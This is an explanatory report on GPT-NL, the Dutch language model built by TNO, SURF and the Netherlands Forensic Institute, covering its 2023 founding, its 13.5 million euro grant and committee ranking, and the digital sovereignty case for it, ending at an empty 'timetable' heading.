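# The founding of GPT-NL, the Dutch language model of TNO, SURF and the Netherlands Forensic Institute

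## What was announced in November 2023, and who was to do what?

GPT-NL is a language model for Dutch and English that three non-commercial Dutch organisations have been building from scratch with public money. A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict, and so produce, text. TNO, SURF and the Netherlands Forensic Institute (NFI) announced the project on 2 November 2023, almost a year after the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Ministry of Economic Affairs and Climate Policy pledged 13.5 million euros. In its announcement, *The Netherlands starts realisation GPT-NL, its own open AI-language model* (2023), TNO called the model necessary for digital sovereignty, meaning a country's ability to decide for itself how to build, run and govern the digital technology it relies on.

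TNO, the Netherlands Organisation for Applied Scientific Research, does practical research in many fields with businesses and public authorities. TNO (2023) listed GPT-NL with two other projects funded in the same round, one for cleaner vehicle engines and one for building materials made from waste wood, fungi and flax. SURF is a cooperative through which Dutch educational and research institutions develop and buy digital services together, and it runs Snellius, the national supercomputer. The NFI is the state laboratory that examines evidence for criminal cases.

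### What building a model from scratch requires

A language model is trained by repeatedly predicting the next token in a text, where a token is a word, part of a word or punctuation mark. The training software compares each prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its predictions, to make the right token slightly more likely. After hundreds of billions of tokens, the weights encode a good deal of grammar, style and fact. This long and expensive first stage is called pre-training. Fine-tuning then adapts the model to particular tasks with a much smaller set of examples. An organisation can save most of the cost by fine-tuning somebody else's model, but GPT-NL's founders wanted to do the pre-training themselves to avoid relying on texts of unknown origin.

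Even a modest model like this requires a lot of text and computing power. Lensink (2024), a language technology specialist at TNO, set a target of at least 500 billion Dutch tokens for a model that was to be half Dutch and half English. Slides from GPT-NL (2026) describe a model with 26 billion parameters (roughly, weights), trained on 88 high-end H100 chips in 22 linked machines of Snellius. The architecture follows the American company Meta's Llama 3, so "from scratch" applies to the training text and the weights, not the design. Lensink, by then the project's product manager, put the staff at about 25 people across several organisations in TNO's *De ontwikkeling van GPT-NL* (2026).

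Remy Gieling, an AI expert whom the Dutch news channel RTL Z interviewed at the launch, hoped 13.5 million euros would be enough for the project but was "healthily skeptical", according to Computer Weekly's *Netherlands starts building its own AI language model*. Lensink gave the founders' view in *GPT-NL* (2023), an article by Security Delta, the Dutch security cluster that had helped to bring the partners together. She called the sum realistic for a first, basic model, because the project could cheaply get much of what commercial developers pay for: experts from 20 organisations who already knew each other from an earlier plan, datasets from some of those organisations, and computing power. She added that the project had no commercial requirements to meet and could learn from Sweden, which had already built a model called GPT-SW3.

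The data was the least certain part of this calculation. Stoop (2023), an AI student at the University of Amsterdam, pointed out in the column *A Dutch GPT* that newspapers would expect to be paid and that paying for every article would quickly use up the budget.

### A virtual facility in two phases

The founders described GPT-NL as a "virtual facility", partly because its money came from a scheme for applied research facilities that otherwise paid for things like greenhouses and laboratories. Partners could contribute data and knowledge or build applications on the model, and researchers and public bodies could use it to try out language models in fields such as safety, health and education.

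The announcements differed on who would have access to GPT-NL. TNO named academic institutions, researchers and governments. SURF's announcement, which had the same title, added companies and put more emphasis on experimentation and on bringing innovation "back in the hands of end-users". Security Delta's version of 3 November 2023 added general users as well. None of the three set out terms of access. The independent committee that assessed the application had already noted, in its comments on the winning proposals (*Tekst bij gehonoreerde voorstellen FTO*), that the application gave relatively few details on the conditions under which anyone other than TNO, NFI and SURF could use the facility, although open innovation seemed to the committee an important condition for such a project.

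The work was to have two phases. In the first year, the partners would develop the model, with the academic sector actively involved. A phase of "exploitation" would follow, in which people used the model and a connection to the national supercomputer supplied the computing power. Computable, a Dutch trade publication, reported the same plan and named the supercomputer as Snellius. Read literally, the plan included the supercomputer only in the second phase, though pre-training needed it at least as much.

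The second phase was vaguer than the first, and TNO did not say in the announcement how long it would last. Security Delta described it as a platform for running the model. Barbereau and Dom, two TNO employees, presented it in their workshop paper *GPT-NL* (2024) as applied research in sensitive settings: making government letters readable for people with low literacy, working through case law and intercepted communications, talking to robots in healthcare, and helping to draw up requirements for defence purchases.

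### The promises, and who made them

Five promises from these first weeks are specific enough to check later. Some are in the founders' own announcements, while others come only from what reporters wrote after talking to Selmar Smit, TNO's chief scientist and the founder of GPT-NL.

The founders themselves used the word "open" in the title of the announcement. TNO did not define it there, and it can mean published code, published training data, downloadable weights, or all of these. Smit gave the broadest description. Computer Weekly quoted him as telling RTL Z, "The source data and the algorithm will be completely public," and he explained that people would be able to search the data and object to the use of particular material. A day after the launch, PONT Data&Privacy's *Consortium working on Dutch alternative to ChatGPT* (2023) gave a more cautious description, in which people could view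 the source code and use it under licence conditions.

TNO also promised a step towards "transparent, fair and verifiable use of AI", but nobody can test that promise until it is tied to particular documents. A few months later, Lensink committed the project to publishing all its code, a document on how it made decisions about the dataset, a definition of success with technical and societal benchmarks, and regular reports on ethical dilemmas. For the data she promised dataset cards, which are standard summaries of what a dataset contains. These disclose much less than source data that is "completely public". Barbereau and Dom explained that the project could not publish the datasets themselves because personal or sensitive details might remain in the texts even after cleaning.

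Publishing a model's code and data lets outsiders audit what went into it, which is useful, but does not explain why its billions of weights produced one answer rather than another. Computer Weekly and Computable both reported that openness would let anyone see how GPT-NL reaches its conclusions. Stoop rightly objected that the opacity lies in the basic architecture, because it is hard to work out the criteria behind such a model's choices.

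On lawful data, the founders' own commitment was a brief promise by TNO of "respect for the ownership of data". Press reports gave more detail but were inconsistent. PONT Data&Privacy reported that training would use publicly published data. Smit acknowledged that this might include personal data and said the partners had agreed to keep out anything not anonymised. He added that this would not work "100 percent", so they were also devising a way for citizens to opt out. Three weeks later, Stoop understood the rule to be much stricter, allowing training only on texts that the model's makers had permission to use or on which the rights had expired. That would exclude a newspaper's public website, which is still under copyright, unless they had permission. By 2024 Lensink had settled on a rule close to the stricter one, using texts under permissive licences and making agreements with data holders.

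Of the five, free use has the least support. It does not appear in TNO's announcement. PONT Data&Privacy reported that the consortium planned to offer GPT-NL free of charge to academics and public organisations, and quoted Smit as not ruling out that companies would have to pay. Before the end of the month, Joris den Bruinen, the head of Security Delta, instead described a licensing structure with different rates for academic, non-commercial and commercial use in an article by Security Delta. Some of those rates could have been zero, but Barbereau and Dom later wrote of fees that would cover running costs and reinvestment, without exempting anyone.

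In the same interview, Smit told PONT Data&Privacy that he expected a first version by the end of 2024. TNO itself said only that the first year would be devoted to development, which is consistent with that date but not a commitment to it. In Lensink's timetable from 2024, training already extended into the second quarter of 2025.

Smit also said that the model would work well in both Dutch and English, and admitted that real competition with the American technology companies was impossible on this budget.

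### Why these three

TNO led the project and applied for the grant; the committee's ranking lists it as the applicant, for 13,511,201 euros. Security Delta says that the NFI initiated the project and that Security Delta itself invited TNO early in the process. The ministry's *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken en Klimaat* (2024) explains that the scheme was open to state knowledge institutes as well as applied research organisations, so the NFI could have applied too. The NFI won money in the same round for a separate data project.

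TNO brought years of work on language models and expertise in privacy and anonymisation. The project needed that expertise because the founders had promised to keep personal data out of the training text, and nobody can check hundreds of billions of tokens by hand. Lensink's slides describe the planned cleaning process. Software would first sort documents by whether they were likely to contain personal information, so that it could leave sources such as Wikipedia unchanged. In the remaining files, it would search for fixed patterns to remove phone numbers, credit card numbers and email addresses. A second program would pick out names, separate public figures from private persons, and replace the names of the private persons. Names of people who had opted out would also be removed. Barbereau and Dom add that organisations supplying data would get tools to clean it themselves before handing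 it over, and that other TNO researchers study the biases and social harms of AI.

SURF's obvious contribution was the supercomputer Snellius. In Security Delta's article, Den Bruinen gave a second reason for SURF's involvement: a wide range of partners trusted it enough to put their datasets on its platform. SURF also had people who already helped scientists divide computing work among machines that must keep exchanging results, a skill needed to train a model on dozens of chips at once. It could reach the universities through its members. Barbereau and Dom also mention that Snellius ranks high on a list of energy-efficient supercomputers.

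In *From GPT-NL to WiLLMa to Dealing with AI(-Act)*, a SURF presentation, Hankel says SURF joined to develop hands-on skills, nurture a diverse innovation ecosystem, strengthen Dutch data and benchmarks, and publish a state-of-the-art model centred on Dutch. GPT-NL was one of several AI projects at SURF. Computer Weekly reported at the launch that SURF was also developing its own language model for education and research. Hankel also describes a hub for running many different models on local machines, and lists GPT-NL as a candidate for it, with a question mark.

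The NFI needed language models before ChatGPT appeared. "Language models have been indispensable for investigative work for many years," Erwin van Eijk, who heads its division for digital and biometric traces, told Security Delta. Investigators seize far more text than people can read in the time a case allows, and software that sorts it also spares them some of the traumatising material. Van Eijk complained that the NFI lacked the resources to build larger models just as criminals' messages were becoming more cryptic. Commercial models were unsuitable because the results go into criminal cases and the NFI must be able to account for how it obtained them.

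The NFI, as a first user, told PONT Data&Privacy that it had in mind tasks such as identifying voices and recognising the author of an online message. It also said that the other parties in a criminal case must be able to get an explanation of how the model works and how it was trained, which is a stricter requirement than an office chatbot has to meet.

Barbereau and Dom write that each partner has a specific role, "ensuring checks-and-balances between one another". Both work at TNO, which they disclose along with their own confirmation bias, and they thank Smit for a friendly review of the paper. They describe a division of labour in which TNO helps prepare the data, SURF supplies the machine and the NFI tries out the result. A check would require more, such as a right for one partner to inspect or stop another's work, but they name no such right and no procedure for settling disputes.

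TNO's later publications do not supply one either. The 2026 progress report and TNO's project page, *GPT-NL*, describe a formal voice for data providers, through a body called the Content Board, but not the relations among the three makers. In 2023 the assessment committee had advised checking with TNO how the intended collaboration would work. The partners' dependence on one another gave them some leverage. TNO could not train the model without SURF's machine, and the NFI had good reason to object to a model it could not explain in court. But if one partner objected, no published rule obliged the other two to take the objection into account.

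## How did the project win 13.5 million euros?

GPT-NL's grant came from a general fund for research facilities, where it competed with proposals for greenhouses, a food-safety laboratory and a facility for testing floating wind turbines. An independent committee ranked it 12th of the 14 winning proposals. The committee rated the project's value to society fairly highly but was less sure that TNO had the right people. It also wanted to know who else would get to use the result.

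### A scheme for facilities, not research projects

The scheme is called Faciliteiten Toegepast Onderzoek (FTO), Dutch for applied research facilities, and its money goes back to the Dutch coalition agreement for 2021 to 2025. According to an internal note to the minister of Economic Affairs and Climate Policy, the ministry's *Kamerbrief over toekenningen faciliteiten voor toegepast onderzoek* (2024), she and the minister of Education, Culture and Science had agreed to set aside 500 million euros from a 5-billion fund for research and science, to be spent between 2023 and 2031. The application form, *Format Projectplan*, from the Netherlands Enterprise Agency (RVO), which administers the scheme, gives the amount as 475 million. The ministry's figure includes RVO's administrative costs, which may explain the difference.

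The scheme was meant to help applied research facilities catch up on upkeep and modernisation. In her letter to parliament of April 2024, the minister wrote that a large backlog had built up. Applied research organisations, such as Wageningen Research, and state knowledge institutes, such as the public health institute RIVM, could apply for money to build or renovate facilities.

Applicants could not ask for money to do research. Four months after recommending GPT-NL, the committee wrote in RVO's *Strategische Agenda Faciliteiten Toegepast Onderzoek* (2024) that building or upgrading a facility is not a research project, although applicants should explain what new research the facility would make possible. Filling a database with data did not qualify by itself either.

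This rule probably explains the name "virtual facility", since training a language model looks much like a research and development project. TNO titled its application "Faciliteit voor een soeverein Nederlands taalmodel" (facility for a sovereign Dutch language model), which put it in the category that the scheme funded. RVO also asked every applicant when construction and "exploitation" would start, and TNO later announced these two phases for GPT-NL. The link between the rule and the name is still an inference, and the shared service that TNO announced can reasonably be called a facility.

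RVO assessed applications to the scheme on two quality criteria, research quality and the impact on society, the economy and policy. The scheme was not specifically for AI or digital sovereignty, although Barbereau and Dom write that the government chose GPT-NL as part of a plan to fund projects that foster sovereignty. The application form still left an opening for a project like GPT-NL, because applicants could argue that the Netherlands needed its own position in a field that foreign groups already led.

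### From the call to the letter to parliament

In the spring of 2023, RVO invited all eligible institutes to send in proposals. It received 71, requesting about 1 billion euros in total, twice the budget for the whole period to 2031. Of these, 44 competed for money that year and 27 were for a longer-term agenda. TNO submitted its plan for GPT-NL in May, according to Barbereau and Dom, about six months after the release of ChatGPT. Three of TNO's proposals won, and the committee listed 20 more for possible later funding, including a 6G test network, a quantum computing laboratory and a facility for packaging chips.

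The committee, chaired by Margrethe Jonkman, read the proposals, heard presentations from the institutes and considered assessments by RVO and the ministries. It had been working since May to advise on funding and draw up the longer-term agenda. Because the ministry wanted to commit the first money before the end of 2023, the committee dealt with the funding first. It sent its advice, RVO's *Rangschikking faciliteiten voor toegepast onderzoek* (2023), to the minister on 13 October.

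Officials sent the advice to the minister, Micky Adriaansens, in a note dated 17 October, and she adopted it in full that month. She announced the awards on 2 November, the same day TNO, SURF and the NFI presented GPT-NL. The technology news site Silicon Canals quoted her as saying that "knowledge does not enter the market successfully on its own" and that modern research facilities were the basis for staying successful. Her argument was about innovation and competition in general, and GPT-NL was one of 14 items listed in the announcement.

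Parliament did not receive a letter about the awards until 10 April 2024. Officials explained that the committee had still been working on the longer-term agenda, which it delivered on 8 February, and that the minister could now report on both together.

Barbereau and Dom instead date the award to the end of November 2023. The minister must have decided earlier, because on 3 November Security Delta was already describing the 13.5 million euros as awarded. Barbereau and Dom may have meant the formal grant. On 29 November the minister signed a regulation, the *Regeling van de Minister van Economische Zaken en Klimaat* (2023), which set the maximum first-round grants for three other winners: Wageningen Research, the maritime institute MARIN and the aerospace centre NLR. TNO may well have received its formal grant at about the same time. Most likely, the minister decided in October, the award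 was announced on 2 November and the formal grant followed a few weeks later.

### Twelfth of fourteen

The committee recommended 14 of the 44 proposals, for a total of 184,532,910 euros. GPT-NL's share was about 7%. The table shows the highest-ranked proposal and the last five on the list.

| Rank | Proposal | Applicant | Research quality | Relevance | Total | Euros |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
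| 1 | FoodTech Facility | Wageningen | 2.3 | 1.9 | 4.17 | 10,000,000 |
| 10 | JusticeLink (forensic data) | NFI | 1.8 | 2.0 | 3.81 | 24,641,958 |
| 11 | Greenhouses and climate chambers | Wageningen | 1.9 | 1.8 | 3.75 | 4,200,000 |
| 12 | GPT-NL | TNO | 1.7 | 2.0 | 3.67 | 13,511,201 |
| 13 | Food and feed safety laboratory | Wageningen | 1.8 | 1.8 | 3.67 | 14,887,362 |
| 14 | Data analysis portal | RIVM | 1.6 | 2.0 | 3.63 | 28,797,186 |

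The committee marked each proposal from 1 to 5 on research quality and on social or economic relevance, and each mark counted for half of the total. The two middle columns appear to show the marks already halved, since they add up to the total, and this makes the scores look lower than they are. The maximum in either column would then be 2.5. Doubling GPT-NL's figures gives about 3.4 out of 5 for research quality and 4.0 for relevance.

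Only RIVM's proposal scored lower than GPT-NL on research quality. GPT-NL scored higher on relevance than the top-ranked FoodTech Facility. Only two of the 14 winners, a digital heritage atlas and TNO's own centre for cleaner engines, beat it on relevance. The committee was evidently more convinced of the need for a Dutch language model than of the plan to build one.

The research quality heading on RVO's form covered more than the technology, including whether the Netherlands had enough talent in the field and how well the facility would fit into existing networks of institutes, authorities and companies. The committee's written reservations about GPT-NL concerned expertise and cooperation, so they may account for much of the low mark for research quality, which did not necessarily reflect doubts about the technology.

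The margins were also small, with about half a point between first and last place. The committee had set the cut-off at a slightly higher total than it thought acceptable, because it expected two later checks to reduce some of the awards. These were a request for detailed budgets and a test against the European Union's state aid rules, which limit subsidies that could distort competition. Two winning proposals, together worth almost 44 million euros, ranked below GPT-NL, so it was not the most exposed. There is little sign that the checks reduced the awards much at first. The maximums that the minister set for Wageningen Research, MARIN and NLR in late November match the recommended sums to within a thousand euros, and Barbereau and Dom still put GPT-NL's grant at 13.5 million in 2024.

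In the same round, the NFI's JusticeLink won 24.6 million euros, almost twice as much as GPT-NL. JusticeLink is a secure data infrastructure meant to help the NFI and WODC, the research centre of the Ministry of Justice and Security, manage and analyse complex and confidential data. The committee hoped that it would also train a new generation of experts. The proposal included cooperation with SURF and TNO, the other two founders of GPT-NL, but JusticeLink is a separate project and none of its money is part of GPT-NL's budget.

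### The committee's reservations

The committee gave its view of GPT-NL in one paragraph of *Tekst bij gehonoreerde voorstellen FTO*. It noted that several Dutch organisations were already building infrastructure for language data, while shared support for training language models and making them available was still taking shape. It said GPT-NL could bring a "unique acceleration" because of its size. But it thought it important how accessible the facility would be and how far it would cooperate with other initiatives.

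The shortage of detail on access for anyone but the three founders was a real weakness. TNO had promised an "ecosystem" of academic institutions, researchers, companies, governments and users, and RVO required consortia to describe clearly how they would arrange use of the facility and its data, both among themselves and for outsiders. Access had to be transparent and non-discriminatory.

The committee's concern about cooperation went beyond GPT-NL. It complained that the digital proposals in general lacked coherence. It asked the water research institute Deltares to lead a joint plan for sharing data among the institutes, with SURF and the universities involved. GPT-NL got its money without waiting for that plan.

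The committee ends the paragraph by advising the ministry to verify the intended collaboration with TNO and, if possible, to use the submitted CVs to check whether the right expertise was available. These checks were awkward to leave until after the selection, but such reservations were not unusual in the round. The committee found budgets generally rather brief. It gave only advice on GPT-NL, but it attached a condition even to the top-ranked FoodTech Facility. The ministry had to ask for a proper specification of 14.2 million euros in building costs, which the applicants had hardly broken down.

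It is also unclear whether the committee had any CVs to check. RVO's form has no field for them, although it asks about the applicants' track record with similar technology. In February 2024 the committee announced that applicants in the next round would have to supply short CVs of their project leaders, which suggests that it had lacked them in the first round.

Adriaansens formally adopted the committee's recommendations in full, but neither she in her letter to parliament nor her officials in their internal note mentioned either check. The letter covers the scheme as a whole, not individual projects. The ministry may have spoken to TNO and looked into the team's expertise without reporting it, but neither document gives any reason to think so.

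### What the grant left for TNO to pay

The scheme paid to create a facility, but not to run it indefinitely. RVO told applicants to develop a business model early, and they had to show how the institution itself would cover the running costs from the fifth year onwards. For a language model, these costs include computing power for its users, staff to maintain it and, eventually, further training on newer text.

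RVO's application form required applicants to estimate how many people would use the facility, compare it with existing alternatives, and set a fee based on a calculation of its cost. For economic activities, they also had to show that the fee was in line with the market. It had no such rule for non-economic use, so TNO could still have let researchers use GPT-NL for free if it found the money elsewhere. A company using the model commercially would have to pay. The non-profit licence fees that Barbereau and Dom describe fit this arrangement as long as any surplus from commercial users goes back into the model. The grant decision may have added other requirements.

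In February 2024 the committee reported that institutes could not continuously invest in maintenance or upgrades from their own budgets, and it called for permanent funding from the ministries. The problem remained in 2025, when the committee gave its advice on the scheme's last round in *Rangschikking faciliteiten voor toegepast onderzoek*, which van Tol-Wessels and Smailbegovic drafted.

In that round, TNO applied for 9,548,451 euros for GenAI4NL, a successor to GPT-NL. GenAI4NL was to be a facility for building and fine-tuning models that handle other material as well as text. It would be a facility in a much more literal sense than GPT-NL, with its own hardware, system software, basic models, data and user support. The committee considered TNO the right organisation for it and acknowledged that TNO had made enormous progress on the legal side. But GenAI4NL came joint 13th, and there was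 money for only 11 proposals.

The committee was not convinced that the facility would add much for the Netherlands, because similar work was going on in other countries. It thought that TNO had underestimated the legal costs and that it was too early to build the facility. It also found the business model too focused on TNO, an objection similar to the one it had raised in 2023 about access to GPT-NL. TNO had also weakened its case by giving other proposals priority over this one.

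## Why build a Dutch model, and does the sovereignty argument hold?

The founders gave five reasons why the Netherlands needed its own language model, usually grouping them under "digital sovereignty". Most of these reasons support running a language model on Dutch machines, whoever made it. Only the wish to keep expertise in the country clearly requires training a model there from scratch.

### The founders' five reasons

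The founders' main reason for building a Dutch model was the country's dependence on foreign companies. Barbereau and Dom wrote in 2024 that American and Chinese companies develop and own almost all large language models, keep researchers from examining them, and can lock in customers who build services on them. On this argument, a country that relies on these companies cannot decide for itself how the technology works, so it needs its own model. The first premise, about who develops the models, is sound. *Open en Europese taalmodellen bij de overheid*, a 2026 TNO report by Van der Weide, van Baalen and colleagues for the Ministry of the Interior and Kingdom Relations, cites a count by the research group Epoch AI. Of the language models released since 2025, 39% were American, about 37% Chinese and 8% European.

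The risk became concrete in June 2026, when Dutch users abruptly lost access to Fable, a model from the American company Anthropic. Paul Keller's *GPT-NL respects copyright* (Open Future, 2026) describes the anxious Dutch debate about dependency that followed. A supplier can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot easily take back weights that a ministry has already downloaded. Downloaded weights offer the same protection whether they are Dutch, French or Chinese. A Dutch public owner adds some assurance about later versions, since a European company can be bought. Van der Weide and colleagues note that 30% of Europe's "unicorns", start-ups worth over a billion dollars, moved abroad between 2008 and 2021. Lensink answered such worries by saying that TNO "will never become American".

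The legal argument for a Dutch model starts with Barbereau and Dom's claim that nobody can guarantee that the existing providers comply with Dutch and European law. Public bodies have to obey the law, so they need a model whose makers have attended to privacy and copyright at every step. Smit went further in July 2025, telling the Dutch innovation news site IO+ that governments and large companies were using models "not in line with our legislation". If the law were enforced, he said, GPT-NL would be nearly the only model allowed on the Dutch market.

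On copyright, Smit's claim depends on a strict reading of the law. Keller points out that the European copyright directive lets developers mine text they can lawfully access, even for commercial training, unless the rightholder has opted out. GPT-NL's rule of using only text with positive permission therefore goes beyond what copyright law requires. Apertus, a public Swiss model, is trained on text from the open web, excluding material whose owners have objected. Keller's argument does not settle the privacy question.

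The third reason was language. Barbereau and Dom argued that Dutch makes up a small part of the text behind the big models, that developers probably scraped it from the internet, and that most of the resulting Dutch is in effect translated. They argued that cultural references and nuances get lost, and that training on text from the Netherlands would restore them. Vanroy (2023), a researcher outside the project at KU Leuven in Belgium, wrote in *Language Resources for Dutch Large Language Modelling* a month after the launch that Dutch lacked models of its own, training data, benchmarks and leaderboards.

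Confidentiality was the most practical reason. Police, courts and ministries hold text they cannot send to a foreign company, so they need a model they can run on their own servers. Any model with downloadable weights meets that need, and the Dutch state already has a local chat tool called Vlam, short for "safe local AI models". According to *Vlam in de ai-pan bij rijksambtenaren* (Monterie, 2026), the government IT provider SSC-ICT developed it with the intelligence service AIVD, and the data, models and infrastructure remain under Dutch control. In a survey of 285 users, 77% said it saved them time.

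But civil servants may not use Vlam for confidential or privacy-sensitive information, and risk analyses and security procedures were still under way in June 2026. Running a model locally is evidently not enough to make it fit for confidential documents, and GPT-NL will have to pass similar checks. Its advantage for the NFI is that investigators can find out what kind of text it was trained on. This matters because, as Van der Weide and colleagues explain, racist or otherwise harmful training material is hard to detect in a finished model.

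Finally, the founders wanted to keep expertise in the country. TNO spoke in 2023 of developing "public expertise and experience", on the assumption that people learn to build language models by building one. Lokke Moerel, a professor of ICT law at Tilburg University who advised the project, argued in TNO's 2026 progress report that a Europe that only writes rules for other people's technology will always be behind and will have no negotiating position. TNO (2025) also published the design of its training software. It argued that sovereignty depends on sharing knowledge of how such a system is built. Keeping expertise in the country could still justify the project if GPT-NL turned out to be mediocre, but not if the people who made it left.

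### What the government allows

Barbereau and Dom supported the legal argument with the government-wide vision on generative AI of January 2024, which they said ruled out American and Chinese systems in public organisations. The cabinet's cover letter to parliament, *Informatie- en communicatietechnologie (ICT)* (2024), was milder. In it, the cabinet wrote that the Netherlands depended largely on language models from outside Europe, which "could" be a risk where they conflicted with European values. It also worried that a few companies with the most data and computing power would extend their market power. It proposed a market in which applications comply with Dutch and European law, and strong support for public and open alternatives. The letter gives a good reason to fund GPT-NL, but it does not ban competing models.

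Barbereau and Dom may have been thinking of a separate, provisional position that the government took in December 2023. Computable reported that organisations often found it too restrictive, and in places unclear. In 2025 the government replaced it with the *Overheidsbreed standpunt voor de inzet van generatieve AI*, which covers all layers of government and was coordinated by the Ministry of the Interior and Kingdom Relations. Public bodies may now buy, develop and use generative AI if they comply with the law, have a clear purpose, analyse the risks and make agreements with the supplier. These agreements should cover data sharing, how long the supplier keeps data, and whether it may retrain its models on what users type in. Civil servants may not use chatbots on consumer terms, even individually, because those terms leave no room for such agreements.

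The change weakens the claim that the state needs GPT-NL to use generative AI lawfully. A ministry with a proper contract can use an American model. The government still prefers open models and recommends applications developed and managed in Europe, partly because some other applications handle Dutch poorly and partly to avoid unwanted dependence. Zsolt Szabó, then state secretary for digitalisation, also promised to study whether government AI could run locally by default.

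Despite this preference, the Dutch government still mainly used American models in August 2026, as far as Van der Weide and colleagues knew. In workshops that March, officials had discussed a firmer rule, "open or European, unless", which would require organisations to explain any other choice. Meanwhile, the Ministry of the Interior and Kingdom Relations had taken the lead in testing GPT-NL and developing it further, according to Digital Government's *GPT-NL preparing for next phase* (2026).

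### Sovereignty layer by layer

A country can have digital sovereignty over some parts of a system but not others. Van der Weide and colleagues describe digital technology as a "stack" of layers, with raw materials, chips and networks at the bottom, cloud services and data in the middle, and the model, the application and the user's screen at the top. A ministry that uses a model from the French company Mistral through Microsoft's cloud, for example, still depends on an American company.

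GPT-NL does well on data, though some of its sources are foreign. Van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues (2026) describe the public part of its training text as 36 billion Dutch tokens found in no other training corpus, along with far larger amounts of English and computer code from existing collections. The team filtered these collections again to meet its own rules, so it controls what went in even where others collected the data.

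The model layer is Dutch in the most important sense, because TNO and its partners hold the weights and decide who gets them. The architecture comes from Meta's Llama 3, but Meta cannot switch off a published design. The model was also trained in the Netherlands, on SURF's Snellius. Where it runs in everyday use depends on the customer. An organisation can install GPT-NL on its own servers, and TNO is working on a hosted version, which Moerel hopes will run on a sovereign cloud. A customer that ran GPT-NL on an American cloud would give up much of the sovereignty the project had gained.

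Dutch control does not extend to the chips. The American company Nvidia designed the H100s in Snellius, and van der Weide and colleagues say that even a fully open European model does not guarantee sovereignty if it runs on non-European cloud infrastructure and chips. This dependence does harm more slowly than dependence on a hosted chatbot. If sales to the Netherlands stopped, the chips already installed would keep working and so would GPT-NL, but a larger successor would be difficult to train. TNO's claim on its project page of "full control over the model, the data and the choices we make" is fair for the things it names, but it does not cover the chips.

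At the top of the stack, in the software people use all day, TNO's own rule for generative AI is "Copilot, tenzij" (Copilot, unless). This makes a Microsoft product the default and leaves only the exceptions for GPT-NL. TNO explains that many of its projects involve classified or privacy-sensitive documents, and it is testing GPT-NL on its own servers for such work. The rule is sensible for an organisation that wants the most capable assistant for ordinary tasks, and it fits the confidentiality argument closely, but it fits badly with the argument about dependence. If the organisation that leads GPT-NL uses Copilot by default, most of its staff's habits, documents and licence fees will stay with Microsoft. The officials' proposed rule of "open or European, unless" would instead require a reason for choosing a product like Copilot.

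The state has started working on this layer separately. Monterie reports that three government IT organisations are developing a sovereign digital workplace to replace Microsoft components step by step, and hope to move the first test users to it in 2027.

Moerel proposes a two-track policy to address these gaps. On one track, Europe invests in digital infrastructure and services that meet its own rules and public values. On the other, it remains part of worldwide networks but ensures that no single supplier can bring it to a halt. She wants Europe to be strong enough to cooperate without being vulnerable, which does not require it to make everything itself. By that standard, GPT-NL's reliance on foreign chips does not refute the case for building it. But the project belongs entirely to the first track, so others will have to find a second source of chips.

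### The objections

Stoop thought the money would be better spent elsewhere. In his 2023 column he asked whether a student would want to base a thesis on a model known to be nowhere near the state of the art, and he proposed research into a different, less opaque kind of model. In 2025 Smit was aiming for something like GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, and admitted that this was a few years behind.

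Lensink replies that GPT-NL does not have to match the best models in the world, as long as it adds value in practice. IO+ (2026) summed up a talk she gave that April with the words "good enough". This is reasonable for a narrow task such as simplifying a government letter, and the government itself notes that smaller models sometimes suit specialised work better. But the competition for such tasks has changed since 2023. An organisation that wants to keep its text on its own systems can now download far better models than GPT-3.5 for free, so GPT-NL has to be good enough compared with those. Moerel partly concedes the point about money, saying that sovereign alternatives are expensive and that the Dutch are more willing to pay for an experiment than to keep funding it.

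Adapting one of those free models would have been much cheaper. Vanroy did this in 2023 by training Meta's Llama 2 further on Dutch web pages and then on artificial instructions and conversations. Edwin Rijgersberg, who led the NFI's part of GPT-NL until September 2025, also built an adapted Dutch model, called GEITje. However, *Fietje* (2024), a paper on another small open model for Dutch, cites evidence that QLoRA, a popular low-cost adaptation method, may not match full retraining, particularly for languages with complex word forms. This is a reason to avoid QLoRA, but it doesn't justify building a new model from scratch.

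TNO's better reply is that a model adapted from Llama inherits whatever Meta trained it on, including any personal data and disputed copyright material, and adding Dutch text afterwards doesn't remove it. Adaptation can also bring in American influence later, during fine-tuning. In a presentation on GEITje, Rijgersberg explained that no Dutch conversations existed for fine-tuning, so he translated the prompts and had OpenAI's GPT-4 write the dialogues. He noted that GPT-NL was going to make real data. TNO's reply is strong for forensic evidence, where the NFI must be able to account for its tools, but an adapted model would probably have been better value for the state for most office work. The two approaches also help each other. Vanroy has since worked on GPT-NL's public corpus, which others can use to improve adapted models.

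Other critics accept the goal but think the Netherlands is too small to pursue it alone. Van der Meulen (2026), a linguist and former adviser to the Taalunie (the joint Dutch-Flemish language organisation), writes in *Dutch Needs Its Own AI Models* that neither the Dutch nor the Flemish government can supply the necessary people and money by itself. He sees the sense of working at European level but reports concerns that decisions there would come too slowly. He favours cooperation among the countries that share the language. In May 2026 a Taalunie working group presented a plan for this, with a centre of expertise and linked data collections, but no government had yet committed to carrying it out.

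The founders always presented GPT-NL as a contribution to Europe too. Barbereau and Dom expected other member states to learn from it, and Moerel says that some now ask how the Dutch persuaded their news publishers to take part. A national team was well placed to make that agreement because it could deal with one trade association under one country's law. Computing power and engineering are easier to share, and on those the European objection has largely prevailed. TNO is exploring a multilingual successor, called "GPT-EU 2+" in GPT-NL's slides. In August 2026, Digital Government reported that four European governments had joined forces on EuropAI, a project to speed up the use of sovereign generative AI.

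The argument about language has weakened most. Commercial models already write good Dutch, as Lensink, among others, has said. Van der Meulen describes a presentation to the Taalunie in which she and Tanguy Coenen of the Flemish research institute imec showed that most language models understand and produce Dutch quite well. The remaining claim is about culture. Van der Meulen argues that models trained mainly on English text reflect an English-speaking view of the world on subjects such as politics and relations between men and women.

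That is plausible, but it is not clear that GPT-NL would solve the problem. Rijgersberg estimates that only about a tenth of its training text is Dutch, though Van der Weide and colleagues write that the amount of text in a language does not necessarily determine how well a model handles that language. Dutch text also does not automatically represent the Dutch. Barbereau and Dom expected the contributed data to reflect society and so prevent bias, but the organisations with large archives to contribute are mostly publishers and public bodies. According to Van der Meulen, Surinamese Dutch and the regional dialects still have too little digitised text.

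## How much of the 2023 plan had been delivered by late 2026?

By early December 2026, TNO, SURF and the NFI had trained a language model from scratch, made a licence agreement with the Dutch news publishers and put most of the training text online. But only the participants in a few trials could use the model. A public release was almost two years behind Smit's original estimate, and the three organisations had not announced a price.

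### The timetable

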